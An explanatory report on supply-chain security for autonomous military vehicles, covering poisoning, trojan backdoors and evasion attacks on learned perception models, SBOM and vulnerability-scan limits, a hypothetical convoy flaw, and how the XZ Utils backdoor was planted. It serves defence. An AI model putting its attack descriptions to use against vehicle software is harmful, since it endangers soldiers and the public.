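# Software supply-chain security and adversarial manipulation of learned components in autonomous military vehicles

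## How an autonomous vehicle's software is supplied and where it can be altered

Software supply-chain security means keeping a program sound on its way from the people who write its parts to the machine that runs it. The supply chain includes everyone who contributes to the program, as well as its source code, shared libraries, build tools, trained models, data and update channels. An autonomous military vehicle is a truck, drone, boat or other platform driven by software instead of a crew. Programmers wrote some of that software as instructions. The rest consists of learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data. A typical example is an object detector that identifies people and trees in a camera image.

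An attacker may tamper with the code, the data or a model before delivery. An attacker may also change what the vehicle senses, for instance by sticking a pattern on a road sign, so that an unaltered model gives a wrong answer.

Armed forces now buy autonomous vehicles for regular use. In June 2026, the US Marine Corps was pursuing a first production contract for fully autonomous ground vehicles, worth $20 million, according to Seck's *USMC awards $20 million contract for first autonomous ground vehicles* (2026). In April, the US Army had asked industry for an uncrewed vehicle to carry supplies to frontline troops and bring casualties back, according to SOFX's *Army's New Robotics Hub Seeks Dual-Role UGV for Resupply and Casualty Evacuation* (2026). A vehicle of that kind is a convenient example, but the details of its software have to come from comparable machines whose builders have published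 theirs.

### From sensor to wheel

The chain begins with the sensors. The *Autonomous Ground Vehicle Security Guide*, a short civilian guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), lists the usual ones: cameras, used singly or in pairs to measure depth; lidar, which times pulses of light to build a three-dimensional picture; radar; acoustic sensors; and satellite positioning combined with inertial sensors.

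Suppose a tree has fallen across the track and a soldier is walking beside it. Perception software uses images and lidar points to locate drivable ground, the tree and the soldier. Localisation software determines the vehicle's position and heading. Prediction software estimates where the soldier will be over the next few seconds. The planner computes a path that avoids both the tree and the soldier, and the controller converts that path into steering angles and throttle settings many times a second. A drive-by-wire system, the electronic link through which a computer operates the steering, throttle and brakes, passes those settings to the actuators that move the vehicle. *A Successful Integration of the Robotic Technology Kernel (RTK)* (2022) describes one such system, in which Army autonomy software controlled a small Polaris electric vehicle through a commercial drive-by-wire system from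 Dataspeed, and a phone and a laptop sent commands over Wi-Fi.

*Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (Dede, Naydenov and colleagues, 2021) surveyed which of these steps used machine learning in civilian cars. Perception mostly did, usually through convolutional neural networks, which pass learned filters over an image. Localisation still relied on classical methods, which track fixed landmarks from frame to frame and compute the vehicle's motion from their shift. Prediction used both hand-written motion models and networks trained on sequences. Many planners used hand-written graph search such as Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest route through a network of points. Dede and colleagues thought learned planning and control were still at an early stage. They worked mainly from published research, because carmakers disclose little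 about what they install.

Learned components have since spread to later stages of the software. *The Unified Autonomy Stack* (2026), an open-source system from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology for aerial and ground robots, builds on advances in perception, planning and learned control policies. In *Deploying Foundation Model-Enabled Air and Ground Robots in the Field* (2025), a planner uses a large general-purpose model to pick actions such as mapping a region or inspecting an object, and separate driving software carries them out.

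Even a hand-written planner offers limited protection, because it plans from the learned description of the scene. If the detector labels a fallen tree as tall grass, a planner that works correctly will still compute a path through it.

Off-road driving also requires nearly all of this software to run on the vehicle. Satellite positioning and communications often fail away from roads, and remote computing depends on a radio link and adds delay. The one-fifth-scale *AlphaTruck* (2026) therefore runs its whole autonomy stack on board. Its speed is limited to about 10 metres per second because, above that, smeared sensor data degrade the position estimate and the sensors' range leaves too little time to react.

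### From library to fielded vehicle

Even a small research robot can depend on many suppliers. The ground robot in *Deploying Foundation Model-Enabled Air and Ground Robots in the Field* has a chassis, depth camera, lidar, satellite receiver, inertial unit, processor and graphics card, each from a different maker. Two published research programs supply its position estimate and its map of open ground. In *Supply Chain Dilemmas*, a talk he gave as head of the information office at DARPA, the US defence research agency, Scherlis (2021) listed what a system's bill of materials has to cover: vendor components, custom components, networked services, open-source code, the tools that build it all, and the "glue" that joins it. Buyers can inspect only some of these. Scherlis also warned of hidden correlations, such as when two apparently independent parts depend on the same library.

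The Army's own driving software is layered in this way. Its Robotic Technology Kernel is a government-owned library of reusable modules. *Collaborative Migration of an Autonomous Ground Vehicle Software System to ROS 2* (2021) explains that the kernel is built on the Robot Operating System (ROS), an open-source framework through which the programs on a robot exchange messages. Six companies won awards, most of them about $750,000, to add functions such as path planning and perception to the kernel or its operator interface, according to Inside Defense's *Six companies get Army awards to expand ground vehicle autonomy*. The Marine Corps adopted a version of the kernel from Army supply convoys to drive an anti-ship missile vehicle, according to the U.S. Army's *Marines adopt Army autonomous software for ROGUE Fires*, so a flaw in the shared modules could affect both services' vehicles.

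Other vehicles get their autonomy from a commercial supplier. *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy* (John, 2025) reports that in August 2025 the Army gave three companies about $15.5 million in total to put their own software on existing Infantry Squad Vehicles. One of them, Overland AI, is a university spinoff. According to the U.S. Army's *Army partnerships prepare academia for industry success in ground autonomy* (2026), its co-founder had worked for years with Army researchers, who gave him and his students datasets, sensors and software for rough terrain. Some of the data and software that shaped such a product may therefore predate the company that sells it.

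Learned components add their own steps to the supply path. Developers collect and label data or acquire a dataset, and they often start from a pretrained model that someone else has published and train it further on their own images. A build system compiles the code and packages it with the models. The supplier signs the package cryptographically and releases it. Updates then reach the vehicle over a network or by hand. A photograph in Harper (2026), *U.S. military gearing up for unmanned ground vehicle demo*, shows an Army warrant officer loading configuration files onto an autonomous vehicle during an exercise at Fort Irwin. The U.S. Army also wants a pipeline for software updates "at tactical edge", close to the fighting, according to its *CPE Mission Autonomy Overview* (2026).

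An attacker can act at every stage. SLSA's *Supply chain threats*, part of an open framework for protecting software from tampering, separates source integrity, which means that every change to the source code reflects what the producer intended, from build integrity, which concerns the step from that source to the finished package. It labels the points of attack A to I and notes that each dependency has its own A to I, as do that dependency's dependencies. In the event-stream incident, which SLSA cites, an attacker controlled an innocuous-looking library and published a malicious version with no matching change in its source code, so reviewing the source would not have revealed the attack.

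The table applies this to the vehicle, with the learned parts and the battlefield added.

| Stage | What an attacker could alter | Kind of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream libraries | Source code, or a published package that differs from its source | Code |
| Commercial modules | Code that the buyer may be unable to inspect | Code |
| Training data | Images, sensor recordings or their labels | Data or model |
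| Pretrained models | The model's numbers, or the file that carries them | Data or model; sometimes code |
| Build system | The finished program, while the source stays clean | Code |
| Signing and release | Any file, if the attacker can misuse the signing key | Code, data or model |
| Field update | Software, models or configuration files | Code, data or model |
| Use in the field | The scene in front of the sensors | Misleading a sound model |

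### Three kinds of attack and what a signature can find

Tampering with code means changing the instructions that the vehicle's computers will run. The change may add a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the attacker's chosen trigger is present.

Before a learned component is delivered, an attacker can alter its training data so that the resulting model misbehaves, which is called data poisoning. An attacker with access to the finished model can edit it directly. A model can also carry a backdoor, which security researchers often call a trojan.

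In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the model unchanged and alters the input it receives in use. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's reference for these terms. Two scenarios from CISA show that a supply-chain attack and an evasion attack can have little in common. In the first, an insider at a third-party supplier modifies the circuit boards that process a vehicle's data. In the second, someone alters a stop sign with paint and reflective stickers.

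The standard defence against tampering is an integrity check. The supplier runs the finished file through a hash function, which reduces a file of any size to a short fingerprint, and signs the fingerprint. Before loading the file, the vehicle's computer repeats the calculation. If anyone has changed a single bit since signing, the fingerprints differ and the computer rejects the file.

The signature check detects changes made after signing, but not before. The cyber-security agencies of eight countries, including the US National Security Agency, described the same limit for training data in NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* in March 2026. They wrote that checksums, hashes and signatures compare a copy with its source and cannot show whether the data was altered before publication. A supplier that unknowingly trains a model on poisoned data and signs it in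 good faith therefore delivers a bad model with a valid signature.

Checksums cannot detect an evasion attack, because the attacker alters a sign, road surface or other object outside the vehicle and leaves the software unchanged. The file on board is still identical to the one the supplier shipped, so an investigator who examined it would find no tampering. Any surviving evidence would be the altered object itself and whatever sensor data the vehicle recorded. NCSC New Zealand therefore recommends training the model on adversarial examples beforehand and monitoring its inputs and outputs.

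The three kinds partly overlap. A model file can carry ordinary malicious code that runs when a developer opens it. NCSC New Zealand cites 2025 research in which such files were uploaded to popular sharing platforms and security checks did not flag them. An attacker who steals a model from a supplier can also use it to prepare an evasion attack.

### Why nobody can review a learned component line by line

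A reviewer can check hand-written code against its requirements. If the vehicle must brake when an obstacle is nearer than the stopping distance, some line of the program compares the two distances, and the reviewer can find that line and check that the inequality is the right way round.

An object detector's behaviour is determined by its weights, stored numbers of which there may be many millions. The code that runs the detector is short and repetitive. It multiplies the inputs by the weights, adds the results, applies a simple function and passes the output to the next layer. Training sets all the weights together, and no single weight stands for "tree" or "brake". A poisoned detector and a clean one can run identical code and differ only in their weights, so a reviewer could approve every line of the code without finding the poisoning.

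Reviewers cannot verify a learned model by reading it, so they have to rely on testing, which covers very few of the possible inputs. A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, has 256 to the power of 921,600 possible versions, a number more than two million digits long. Nearly all of those are noise that no camera will ever record, but the rest still far outnumber any test set. Testers can measure how well a detector performs on ordinary scenes, but they have no particular reason to include the one pattern that an attacker chose as a trigger. Tools for explaining what a model computes help, and NCSC New Zealand recommends them, though it describes the field as still evolving.

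### How supply-chain risk management has to change

The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which includes the national counterintelligence centre, issued a short paper on this problem in 2022. Supply-chain risk management means working out who could interfere with a product before it arrives, and reducing their chances of doing so. ODNI considers the existing methods adequate but wants organisations to apply them differently to machine learning, for three reasons.

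The first is that a learned model has no instructions to read. The paper's example is a well-known photograph of a panda, which a model classified with high confidence as a gibbon after researchers added a faint disturbance to the image. In traditional software the code explains every outcome, but researchers had not agreed on why models fail in this way.

Data is the second reason. A conventional assessment covers who wrote the software and who handled it. ODNI wants buyers to also ask where the data came from, how it was collected and transformed, and whether a hostile party had access to it at any point. Such access is easy in some systems because they learn from data that outsiders may legitimately contribute.

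The third is outsourcing. Training is expensive, so many organisations rent the service or download a pretrained model from an open repository. The buyer then has to judge whether the provider might exploit its access at any phase, and needs to know how the model was trained, on what data, and who could access it. This information is part of the model's provenance, a checkable record of where it came from and what people did to it, which ODNI regards as a protection against sophisticated trojans.

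Evasion does not fit neatly into this scheme, as the paper acknowledges. The paper classes adversarial examples as malicious input that need not involve the supply chain, but adds that knowledge of the supply chain, or control over part of it, makes them easier to produce. A buyer who secures every supplier therefore makes evasion harder but does not prevent it.

The paper raises the right questions, but in five pages it gives no method for answering them. A program office that asks a vendor who labelled its images may learn that the vendor bought the dataset and doesn't know. The eight-country guidance is more practical. It recommends quarantining and testing outside data, keeping a registry of approved model versions, choosing file formats that cannot carry executable code, and requiring an inventory of components for both software and models. Its evidence that the danger is real is weaker,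 because it refers to reports of hostile actors already poisoning training data but describes no case in detail. Nothing in it concerns a military vehicle.

### Who does what in a US defence purchase

The program office, the government team that buys a system and keeps it in service, writes the requirements and decides what security evidence the contract will demand. The prime contractor holds that contract, assembles the vehicle and is responsible for all of it. This responsibility can extend to code the contractor did not write. *An Open, ROS2, AGVRA-Based Autonomy Software Architecture* (Thomasmeyer, St. John and colleagues, 2020) proposes that program offices give manufacturers baseline government software, with the manufacturers remaining responsible for it. Subcontractors supply sensors, modules, models and specialist services. On the Infantry Squad Vehicle project, for instance, Scout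 AI provides the autonomy software, Textron Systems supports the work and a third firm validates safety, according to Military Embedded Systems. Testers measure the vehicle and its models against the requirements. An authorising official then weighs the evidence and grants or refuses an authorization to operate, the formal decision that the system's security risk is acceptable.

That decision covers the whole system. Under the US defence department's guide to securing AI, DoD (2025), an autonomous vehicle goes through the full authorization process as a weapon system, but the model inside it needs no authorization of its own. The team assesses the model separately and adds the results to the vehicle's file. Putting a new model into an approved system typically doesn't require a new authorization either, although the official may insist on one. The guide also states that authorizing officials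 are not responsible for model performance, though it should inform their decision. An official could therefore approve a vehicle on good evidence about passwords, patches and network connections, even if nobody has asked the testers to check whether its detector withstands a doctored sign. In September 2025 the Department of War (2025), as the defence department now calls itself, announced a five-phase replacement for the authorization process that includes continuous monitoring.

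### What military use adds

A military program has to expect foreign intelligence services as well as the thieves, vandals and security researchers that a carmaker worries about. These services can place an insider at a supplier and wait years for the result.

An enemy may also capture the vehicle. DoD lists reverse engineering and model discovery among the threats to AI systems in service, and a captured vehicle makes both much easier. An attacker who has the actual detector can test disguises on it unobserved, with no limit on attempts, until one works. ODNI cites research in which adversarial examples made against one model often worked on another, even when the two had different architectures. Retraining the fleet's models after a capture might therefore leave some of the enemy's disguises working.

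Poor connectivity makes it harder to patch vehicles and to monitor them continuously, since monitoring requires someone to receive the data. *AlphaTruck* puts all computing on board because communication links are unreliable. Such links also delay patches sent to the vehicle and warnings sent back from it.

Military equipment also tends to outlast the software it runs on. The Army built its Robotic Technology Kernel on the first generation of ROS, which the open-source project planned to replace in May 2025, so the Army had to pay for a migration on the project's schedule. Robotics 24/7's *DoD Chooses Stratom for Stage II* notes that DoD's own controlled edition of ROS was also built on the first generation. Learned components age in a similar way. DoD does not apply its guide retroactively to systems already in service, though it asks their owners to adopt it at upgrades and annual reviews.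 By then the supplier may no longer have the training data, or anyone on staff who remembers where it came from.

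## A security scan of three open-source driving systems

Outsiders cannot inspect most military driving software, but anyone can download the code of several civilian driving systems. *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Supply Chain for Autonomous Vehicles* (Haque, Erfan and colleagues, 2025) reports a scan of three of them. Apollo, from the Chinese company Baidu, is meant for largely driverless cars. So is Autoware, which runs on ROS 2, the framework to which the US Army has been moving its own driving software. The third, comma.ai's openpilot, keeps a car in its lane and controls its speed while a human driver watches the road.

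The team used static analysis tools, which read source code without running it and flag patterns that often accompany mistakes. Flawfinder searches C and C++, the languages of most perception and control code, for functions that programmers tend to misuse. Bandit does a similar job for Python. Semgrep accounts for code structure and handles more than 30 languages. It also checks a project's third-party libraries against published security warnings. The team repeated the library check with Microsoft's sbom-tool, which lists a project's components, and Grype, which compares such a list with databases of known vulnerabilities.

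| | Apollo | openpilot | Autoware Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and C++ files analysed | 1,957 | 432 | 605 |
| Flawfinder findings | 604 | 310 | 26 |
| Python files analysed | 314 | 481 | 25 |
| Bandit findings | 121 | 1,179 | 9 |
| Semgrep code findings | 71 | 57 | 7 |
| Libraries Semgrep checked | 1,515 | 314 | 0 |
| Semgrep library findings | 91 | 1 | 0 |
| Grype library findings | 84 | 3 | 0 |

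Haque and colleagues concluded from the Semgrep results that Apollo had the largest security exposure, but Apollo is also by far the largest of the three systems. Flawfinder reported more findings per file in openpilot (about 0.7) than in Apollo (about 0.3). This comparison is rough because one flagged openpilot file has 16,827 lines, which suggests it was machine-generated.

### What the counts measure

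A static finding is a line of code worth checking. For example, Flawfinder would flag a line that copies an 8-byte wheel-speed reading into a 16-byte slot in memory, because the same function can overwrite neighbouring memory when the data is too long for the slot. Here the reading always fits, so there is nothing to exploit. (Memory-safe languages such as Rust block most overwriting of this kind.) Haque and colleagues warn of false positives, and they report neither a manual check of the findings nor a working attack.

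The study's summary table lists 1,179 vulnerable Python files in openpilot, which cannot be right because only 481 were analysed. The "vulnerable files" column almost certainly counts findings, since its figure equals the number of findings in the Python rows for all three projects.

Those 1,179 findings make up just over half of everything that Flawfinder and Bandit reported across the three projects. Most of them fall under CWE-703, improper handling of exceptional conditions. This is a broad class in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of programming mistake. According to *B101*, the documentation for one of Bandit's rules, Bandit puts every use of Python's "assert" statement in this class. An assert stops the program if a condition is false. Python drops these statements when it runs in optimised mode, so a login check written as an assert would disappear.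 The risk is real, but Bandit rates it low and offers a setting to skip test files, where programmers routinely use assert to check for expected results. Ordinary test code is the most likely explanation for the largest number in the study, although the study does not report which rule produced the findings, and Bandit puts a few other patterns under CWE-703 too.

Semgrep's 135 code findings deserve more attention. The most common type, with 34 findings, is command injection, in which a program builds an operating-system command from text that an attacker may be able to influence. Some of these lines may be in set-up scripts that run only on a developer's computer, but they would still matter because an attacker who controls that computer may be able to alter the software before it ships.

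Semgrep found 91 library vulnerabilities in Apollo and rated 15 of them critical and 37 high, while Grype rated 10 critical. The Apollo packages that the study names probably belong to the system's browser-based display, because they are all JavaScript packages for building web pages, such as postcss and loader-utils, and Apollo's driving code is in C++ and Python. The packages that Grype flagged in openpilot are written in Ruby, which openpilot's driving code does not use.

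Semgrep found no vulnerable libraries in Autoware Core, but this means very little because it checked none. Software built on ROS 2 certainly has dependencies, but ROS packages declare them in their own format, which the scanners probably did not read. Haque and colleagues instead suggest that the dependencies may be up to date or the codebase more contained. Autoware Core is also only the base of Autoware, and many of the other functions are in a separate, larger collection called Autoware Universe.

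The study opens by citing the car-security company Upstream, which reports that 49.5% of cyberattacks in the automotive sector exploit software vulnerabilities. That figure includes mistakes in a carmaker's own code, so it does not measure how often attackers come in through a supplier.

A larger study points to a weakness earlier in the supply chain, in the research code from which many perception models start. Karvat Camara, Adams and Givigi (2026) analysed 178 models from two public leaderboards for 3D object detection and found that only 7.3% of the repositories met basic production criteria. They also used Bandit, so their security counts should be read with the same caution as openpilot's. Neither study examined the models' weights.

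### Building a component list and matching it

The library checks depend on a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of components with their versions and suppliers. A tool can produce an SBOM before the build by reading the files in which programmers declare the libraries they want. This list tends to include test and build tools that never reach the vehicle, and to miss code that someone copied in by hand. A tool can also record what goes into the program during the build, or try to recognise libraries in the finished file afterwards. The last method works without the supplier's source code but may misidentify libraries. Haque and colleagues ran sbom-tool on downloaded repositories, so Apollo's 1,532 listed components describe the project's files, and a car running Apollo might carry far fewer of them.

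The current official minimum for an SBOM is CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, published in July 2026 with the National Security Agency, the FBI and 15 foreign agencies. It has 17 data fields. Eight give each component's name, version, producer, identifiers, licence, hash value, hash algorithm and relationship to other components. The other nine give the SBOM's author, the author's signature, the SBOM's version, the time of its last change, the name and version of its data format, the name and version of the tool that generated it, and the stage at which the tool ran.

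The 2021 edition called only for top-level dependencies. The new one calls for all components, including the dependencies of dependencies, and for a new SBOM with every release. SBOM authors should state whether missing information is unknown or deliberately withheld. CISA wants recipients to be able to conclude that a newly reported flaw does not affect them if the flawed component is not listed. Anyone who drew that conclusion from an empty list like Autoware Core's would be misled, whereas an entry marked "unknown" would prompt them to ask. SBOMs may leave out files that are not code, and separate guidance covers trained models.

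The document creates no new obligation, so a program office has to write one into the contract. Greenberg Traurig's *Software Bill of Materials Guidance for Government Contractors* (2025) advises companies interested in Golden Dome, the US missile-defence program, that they will need to prepare detailed bills of materials throughout the supply chain.

Once the list exists, a scanner compares each component's identifier and version with published vulnerabilities. Most of these have a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, which records flaws in specific products. Semgrep matched Apollo's copy of tar-fs, a JavaScript package that unpacks archives, to CVE-2024-12905, a flaw that lets a crafted archive overwrite files outside the intended folder. The warning lists version 2.1.2 as one of the fixed releases. Apollo's version requirement for tar-fs already allows 2.1.2,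 so the maintainers could probably remove the flaw by updating their list of installed packages.

The scanner then checks whether the program ever uses the flawed code by following function calls from the points where the program starts. Semgrep labels each library finding as reachable, unreachable or in need of review. Haque and colleagues do not break down Apollo's 91 findings by label, so a patching team cannot tell how many are reachable. Reachability is harder to determine on a robot than in an ordinary application because hostile data may pass through several ROS programs before it gets to the flaw, and a tool that examines one program at a time can miss the route.

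A supplier can do some of the filtering for its customers by issuing a Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) document, which states whether a known flaw affects its product. A good VEX document saves customers from repeating the analysis, but they have to trust the supplier's judgement.

### Ranking a flaw by its effect on the vehicle

This hypothetical example shows how misleading a severity score can be. Army supply trucks drive in convoy, and each truck radios a compressed map of obstacles to the one behind it. A library called PackMap decompresses the map. A researcher discovers that a malformed map crashes PackMap, and publishes the flaw.

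Most published flaws carry a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Version 3.1 is easier to follow than the newer 4.0. It first estimates how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw, by multiplying 8.22 by four factors. The attacker must be within radio range (0.62), faces no special obstacles (0.77), needs no account on the truck (0.85) and needs no help from a user (0.85):

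8.22 × 0.62 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 2.84

It then rates the damage. The crash reveals no data and alters none, but it stops the program completely, which has a value of 0.56:

6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.60

The sum is about 6.43, which the rules round up to 6.5. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 count as medium.

The next step is to check whether an attacker can reach the flawed code. The truck's radio program passes each incoming map to PackMap before checking who sent it, so a map from an unknown sender can reach it. PackMap is also in the log viewer on the mechanics' laptops, where it opens only files from the unit's own trucks. The flaw's published severity score is 6.5 in both places, but the truck is far more exposed.

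The CVSS calculation did not include the effects of a PackMap crash on a moving truck. When PackMap crashes, the obstacle-mapping program crashes too and takes two seconds to restart. If the planner keeps using the last map it received, a truck moving at 8 metres per second covers 16 metres without detecting a soldier who steps into the road. If the planner instead brakes whenever its map is more than 0.2 seconds old, the truck travels 1.6 metres before braking starts, but the enemy can halt the convoy at a place of its choosing by crashing PackMap.

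If PackMap were in Apollo, a team that sorted Grype's results by severity would deal with 45 critical and high vulnerabilities first. Several are in loader-utils, which helps build web pages. Sorting by predicted likelihood of exploitation would not correct the order either. Apollo's highest-ranked package on that measure is ejs, which fills in web-page templates and has an estimated 93.5% chance of exploitation, but attackers exploit it on web servers, so the estimate has little bearing on a truck. A team that traced the path from PackMap to the brakes would fix PackMap before all of these. In the meantime, the team could protect the convoy by making the radio program check the sender first.

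CVSS 4.0 has optional fields for safety, but someone who knows the vehicle has to fill them in, and the maintainer of a compression library doesn't know that the library is used in a truck. Haque and colleagues similarly conclude that the score is useful for sorting dependencies but does not by itself capture the effect on the safety of the whole system.

Civilian road-vehicle rules require some of the missing analysis. ISO/SAE 21434 calls for a threat analysis and risk assessment that continues from the first concept through production and into service. Engineers choose something to protect, such as the ability to brake, and work out how an attacker could interfere with it. They rate the harm and the difficulty of the attack, then decide what to do. PackMap would get the highest rating for harm to safety, whatever its CVSS score. UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to run a cybersecurity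 management system before the authorities will approve a vehicle type.

Both rules focus on the vehicle as a system. Haque and colleagues point out that the rules do not fully standardise checks on the software supply chain, so manufacturers also need SBOMs and secure-development practices. Neither rule binds a US program office, and the United States has not joined the UN agreement behind Regulation 155. An office can still require the ISO/SAE analysis in a contract, but it would have to add military harms, such as a convoy stranded under fire, because the standard covers damage to road users.

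### Patching after the 2026 surge

The scan of the three driving systems predates a steep rise in reported vulnerabilities. Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVEs for 2026 by 13 November. The site CVE.ICU counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the growth to people searching code with AI. Forecasters did not expect this growth. In July, APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reported an updated forecast of roughly 66,000, already more than 46% above the original.

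Attackers exploit only a small share of these flaws, about 1.4% according to VulnCheck. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* found almost the same rate, 14 out of 1,061, among flaws discovered with AI tools. It is less clear whether attacks are growing as fast as discoveries. In the first half of 2026, attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, which VulnCheck considers level with 2024 and 2025. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) cites researchers at the networking company Cisco, who found that published flaws rose 105% in a year while additions to CISA's list of exploited flaws rose 37%. Google estimates that exploitation is up by almost 100%, according to *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026). The companies count different things, so their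 figures don't settle the question. Even on the lower estimates, a patching team has more dangerous flaws to deal with than a year ago, and has to find them among a much larger number of harmless ones. Microsoft's October release, for example, had 1,415 advisories, of which attackers had exploited one.

The public databases that scanners rely on have also fallen behind. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used to add severity scores and lists of affected products to every entry in its National Vulnerability Database. In April 2026, NIST (2026) announced that it would do so only for priority cases, because submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the priorities are flaws already under attack, software used within the federal government and software officially designated as critical. A flaw in a little-known robotics library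 may fit none of these categories. A scanner that depends on NIST's product lists could then miss the flaw even if the SBOM correctly names the library. Grype's matches in Apollo carried identifiers from GitHub's separate database of warnings, which shows the value of consulting more than one database.

Many discovered flaws are not yet in any public database. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which searches code with the company's AI models, had reported more than 23,000 findings by July, but only 126 had become published CVEs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. By 9 November the number had reached 442. An SBOM scan cannot detect flaws that have not been published, including a backdoor that a malicious maintainer has added to a library and nobody has discovered.

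With this many flaws, teams have to choose what to fix first. A CISA directive from June 2026, which Cornelißen recommends as a model, sets deadlines for federal agencies according to four questions: whether the internet can reach the system, whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, and how much control it would give them. In the worst case, an agency has three days to fix the flaw and must check whether someone has broken in. A program office that used these questions unchanged would give the supply convoy's flaws too low a priority, because the trucks are not on the internet, nobody has attacked PackMap before, and a crash gives the attacker no control of the computer. It would need to ask instead whether an enemy can reach the code by radio, through a maintenance laptop or with a captured truck, and what the vehicle would then do.

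Vehicles also take longer to patch than office computers because the team has to rebuild the software, repeat its driving tests, sign the result and get it to trucks that may have no network connection. The median time between a flaw's publication and its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, according to VulnCheck. If a fleet receives new software twice a year, a flaw published just after a release stays in the trucks for about six months. Much of the delay comes from proving that an updated library has not changed how the vehicle behaves, so automated driving tests would shorten it.

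Some library maintainers are also changing how they handle reports of flaws. Since 26 October 2026, the curl project, whose code transfers data for a vast range of devices, has required low- and medium-severity flaws to be reported in public. More than 90% of its reports in recent years fell below high severity, and its maintainer hopes that openness will bring more people to help with them. That is a sensible trade-off for most users, but under the same policy PackMap's flaw would have been public before anyone had written a fix, because its score was medium.

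## The XZ Utils backdoor and the protection of code on its way to the vehicle

In March 2024, an engineer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a free set of compression tools. An attacker had deliberately hidden it there, so no vulnerability database listed it. Most Linux systems include XZ Utils, and *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) reports that nearly 30,000 packages in the Debian and Ubuntu versions of Linux used it. ROS robots usually run on Ubuntu, so a vehicle's builders could easily install XZ Utils without choosing to.

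### How a helpful volunteer took over the project

Lasse Collin had maintained XZ Utils since 2009, largely alone and unpaid. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes how someone using the name Jia Tan came to help him run it. Tan sent a small, harmless patch to the project's mailing list on 29 October 2021, then followed it with more useful ones. In April 2022, an account named Jigar Kumar began complaining that Collin was too slow to accept Tan's patches, although he had already accepted four. In early June, Kumar wrote that Collin had lost interest and that nothing would progress without a new maintainer. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that XZ was "an unpaid hobby project". Two weeks later another account, Dennis Ens, asked why he didn't hand the project to someone else. By the end of June, Collin was describing Tan as practically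 a co-maintainer. Many of the email addresses in these exchanges had never appeared anywhere else online, even in leaked data, and Cox thinks they were probably fakes created to put pressure on Collin.

Tan could change the code directly by the end of 2022 and published a first release in March 2023. Przymus and Durieux (2025) examined the project's 1,020 commits and 307 mailing-list messages in *Wolves in the Repository* and found that Tan did most of the maintenance in 2023, including translations and the build system. In June 2023 a newcomer, Hans Jansen, contributed a small speed improvement that the backdoor later used to get into other programs. Przymus and Durieux say it is unclear whether Jansen was part of the plot. Cox is more suspicious, because Jansen returned in 2024 to promote the backdoored version and has no other presence on the internet.

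### Why the package differed from the public source

Open-source programmers usually work in a public repository. For each release, the maintainer bundles the files into an archive, from which Linux distributions build their packages. The archive normally includes some generated files that aren't in the repository but make building easier, so a difference between the two doesn't look suspicious.

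On 23 February 2024, Tan added most of the backdoor to the public repository, disguised as test files. A compression library needs deliberately damaged files for testing, and reviewers can't read them as text. The next day Tan published version 5.6.0, whose archive included an altered build script that was not in the repository. When a Linux distribution built its package from the archive, the script extracted the hidden code and inserted it into the library. Anyone who built from the repository got a working library without the backdoor.

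The target was OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to remote machines. OpenSSH doesn't use XZ Utils itself, but Debian, Fedora and some other distributions had modified OpenSSH to notify the operating system when it had started, and the library that sends this notification loaded XZ Utils. The backdoor replaced part of the login check so that an attacker with the right private key could run commands without a password. It affected only 64-bit x86 processors. Many robots have Arm processors and would not have been affected, but their developers' computers and build servers often have x86 processors.

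Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on a test machine were using too much processor time. In his warning of 29 March, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) reported that a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3 and that a memory-checking tool was producing odd errors. By then the backdoor had reached Debian's unstable and testing editions, Fedora's development edition and the Fedora 40 beta. The day before the warning, Tan had asked Ubuntu to adopt the compromised version. Few production systems had the backdoor five weeks after the first bad release. A more carefully written backdoor might not have slowed logins enough for anyone to investigate.

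The SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, began at a commercial vendor rather than in an open-source project. Attackers broke into the build system of SolarWinds, an American software company, and inserted malicious code while the company was compiling its network-management product. SolarWinds then signed the result and sent it to customers as an ordinary update. Just Security's *Hiding in Plain Sight* recounted in June 2026 that CISA had attributed the attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service, whereas Jia Tan has never been publicly identified.

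### Which safeguards would have helped

An SBOM would have listed XZ Utils 5.6.1 with the correct version, supplier and hash, and nothing would have looked wrong. Once Red Hat gave the backdoor a CVE number on 28 March, a program office with current SBOMs could have found its affected machines in minutes.

Reviewers could see little of the backdoor in the repository, since the activating script was missing and the rest looked like damaged test data. Requiring a second person to approve every change would have slowed Tan down, but that person would have been Collin, who was short of time and trusted Tan. On 28 February, a change containing a tiny typing error disabled a feature that restricts what the xz program may access. The project's records list Collin as the committer, and Cox thinks he probably missed the error.

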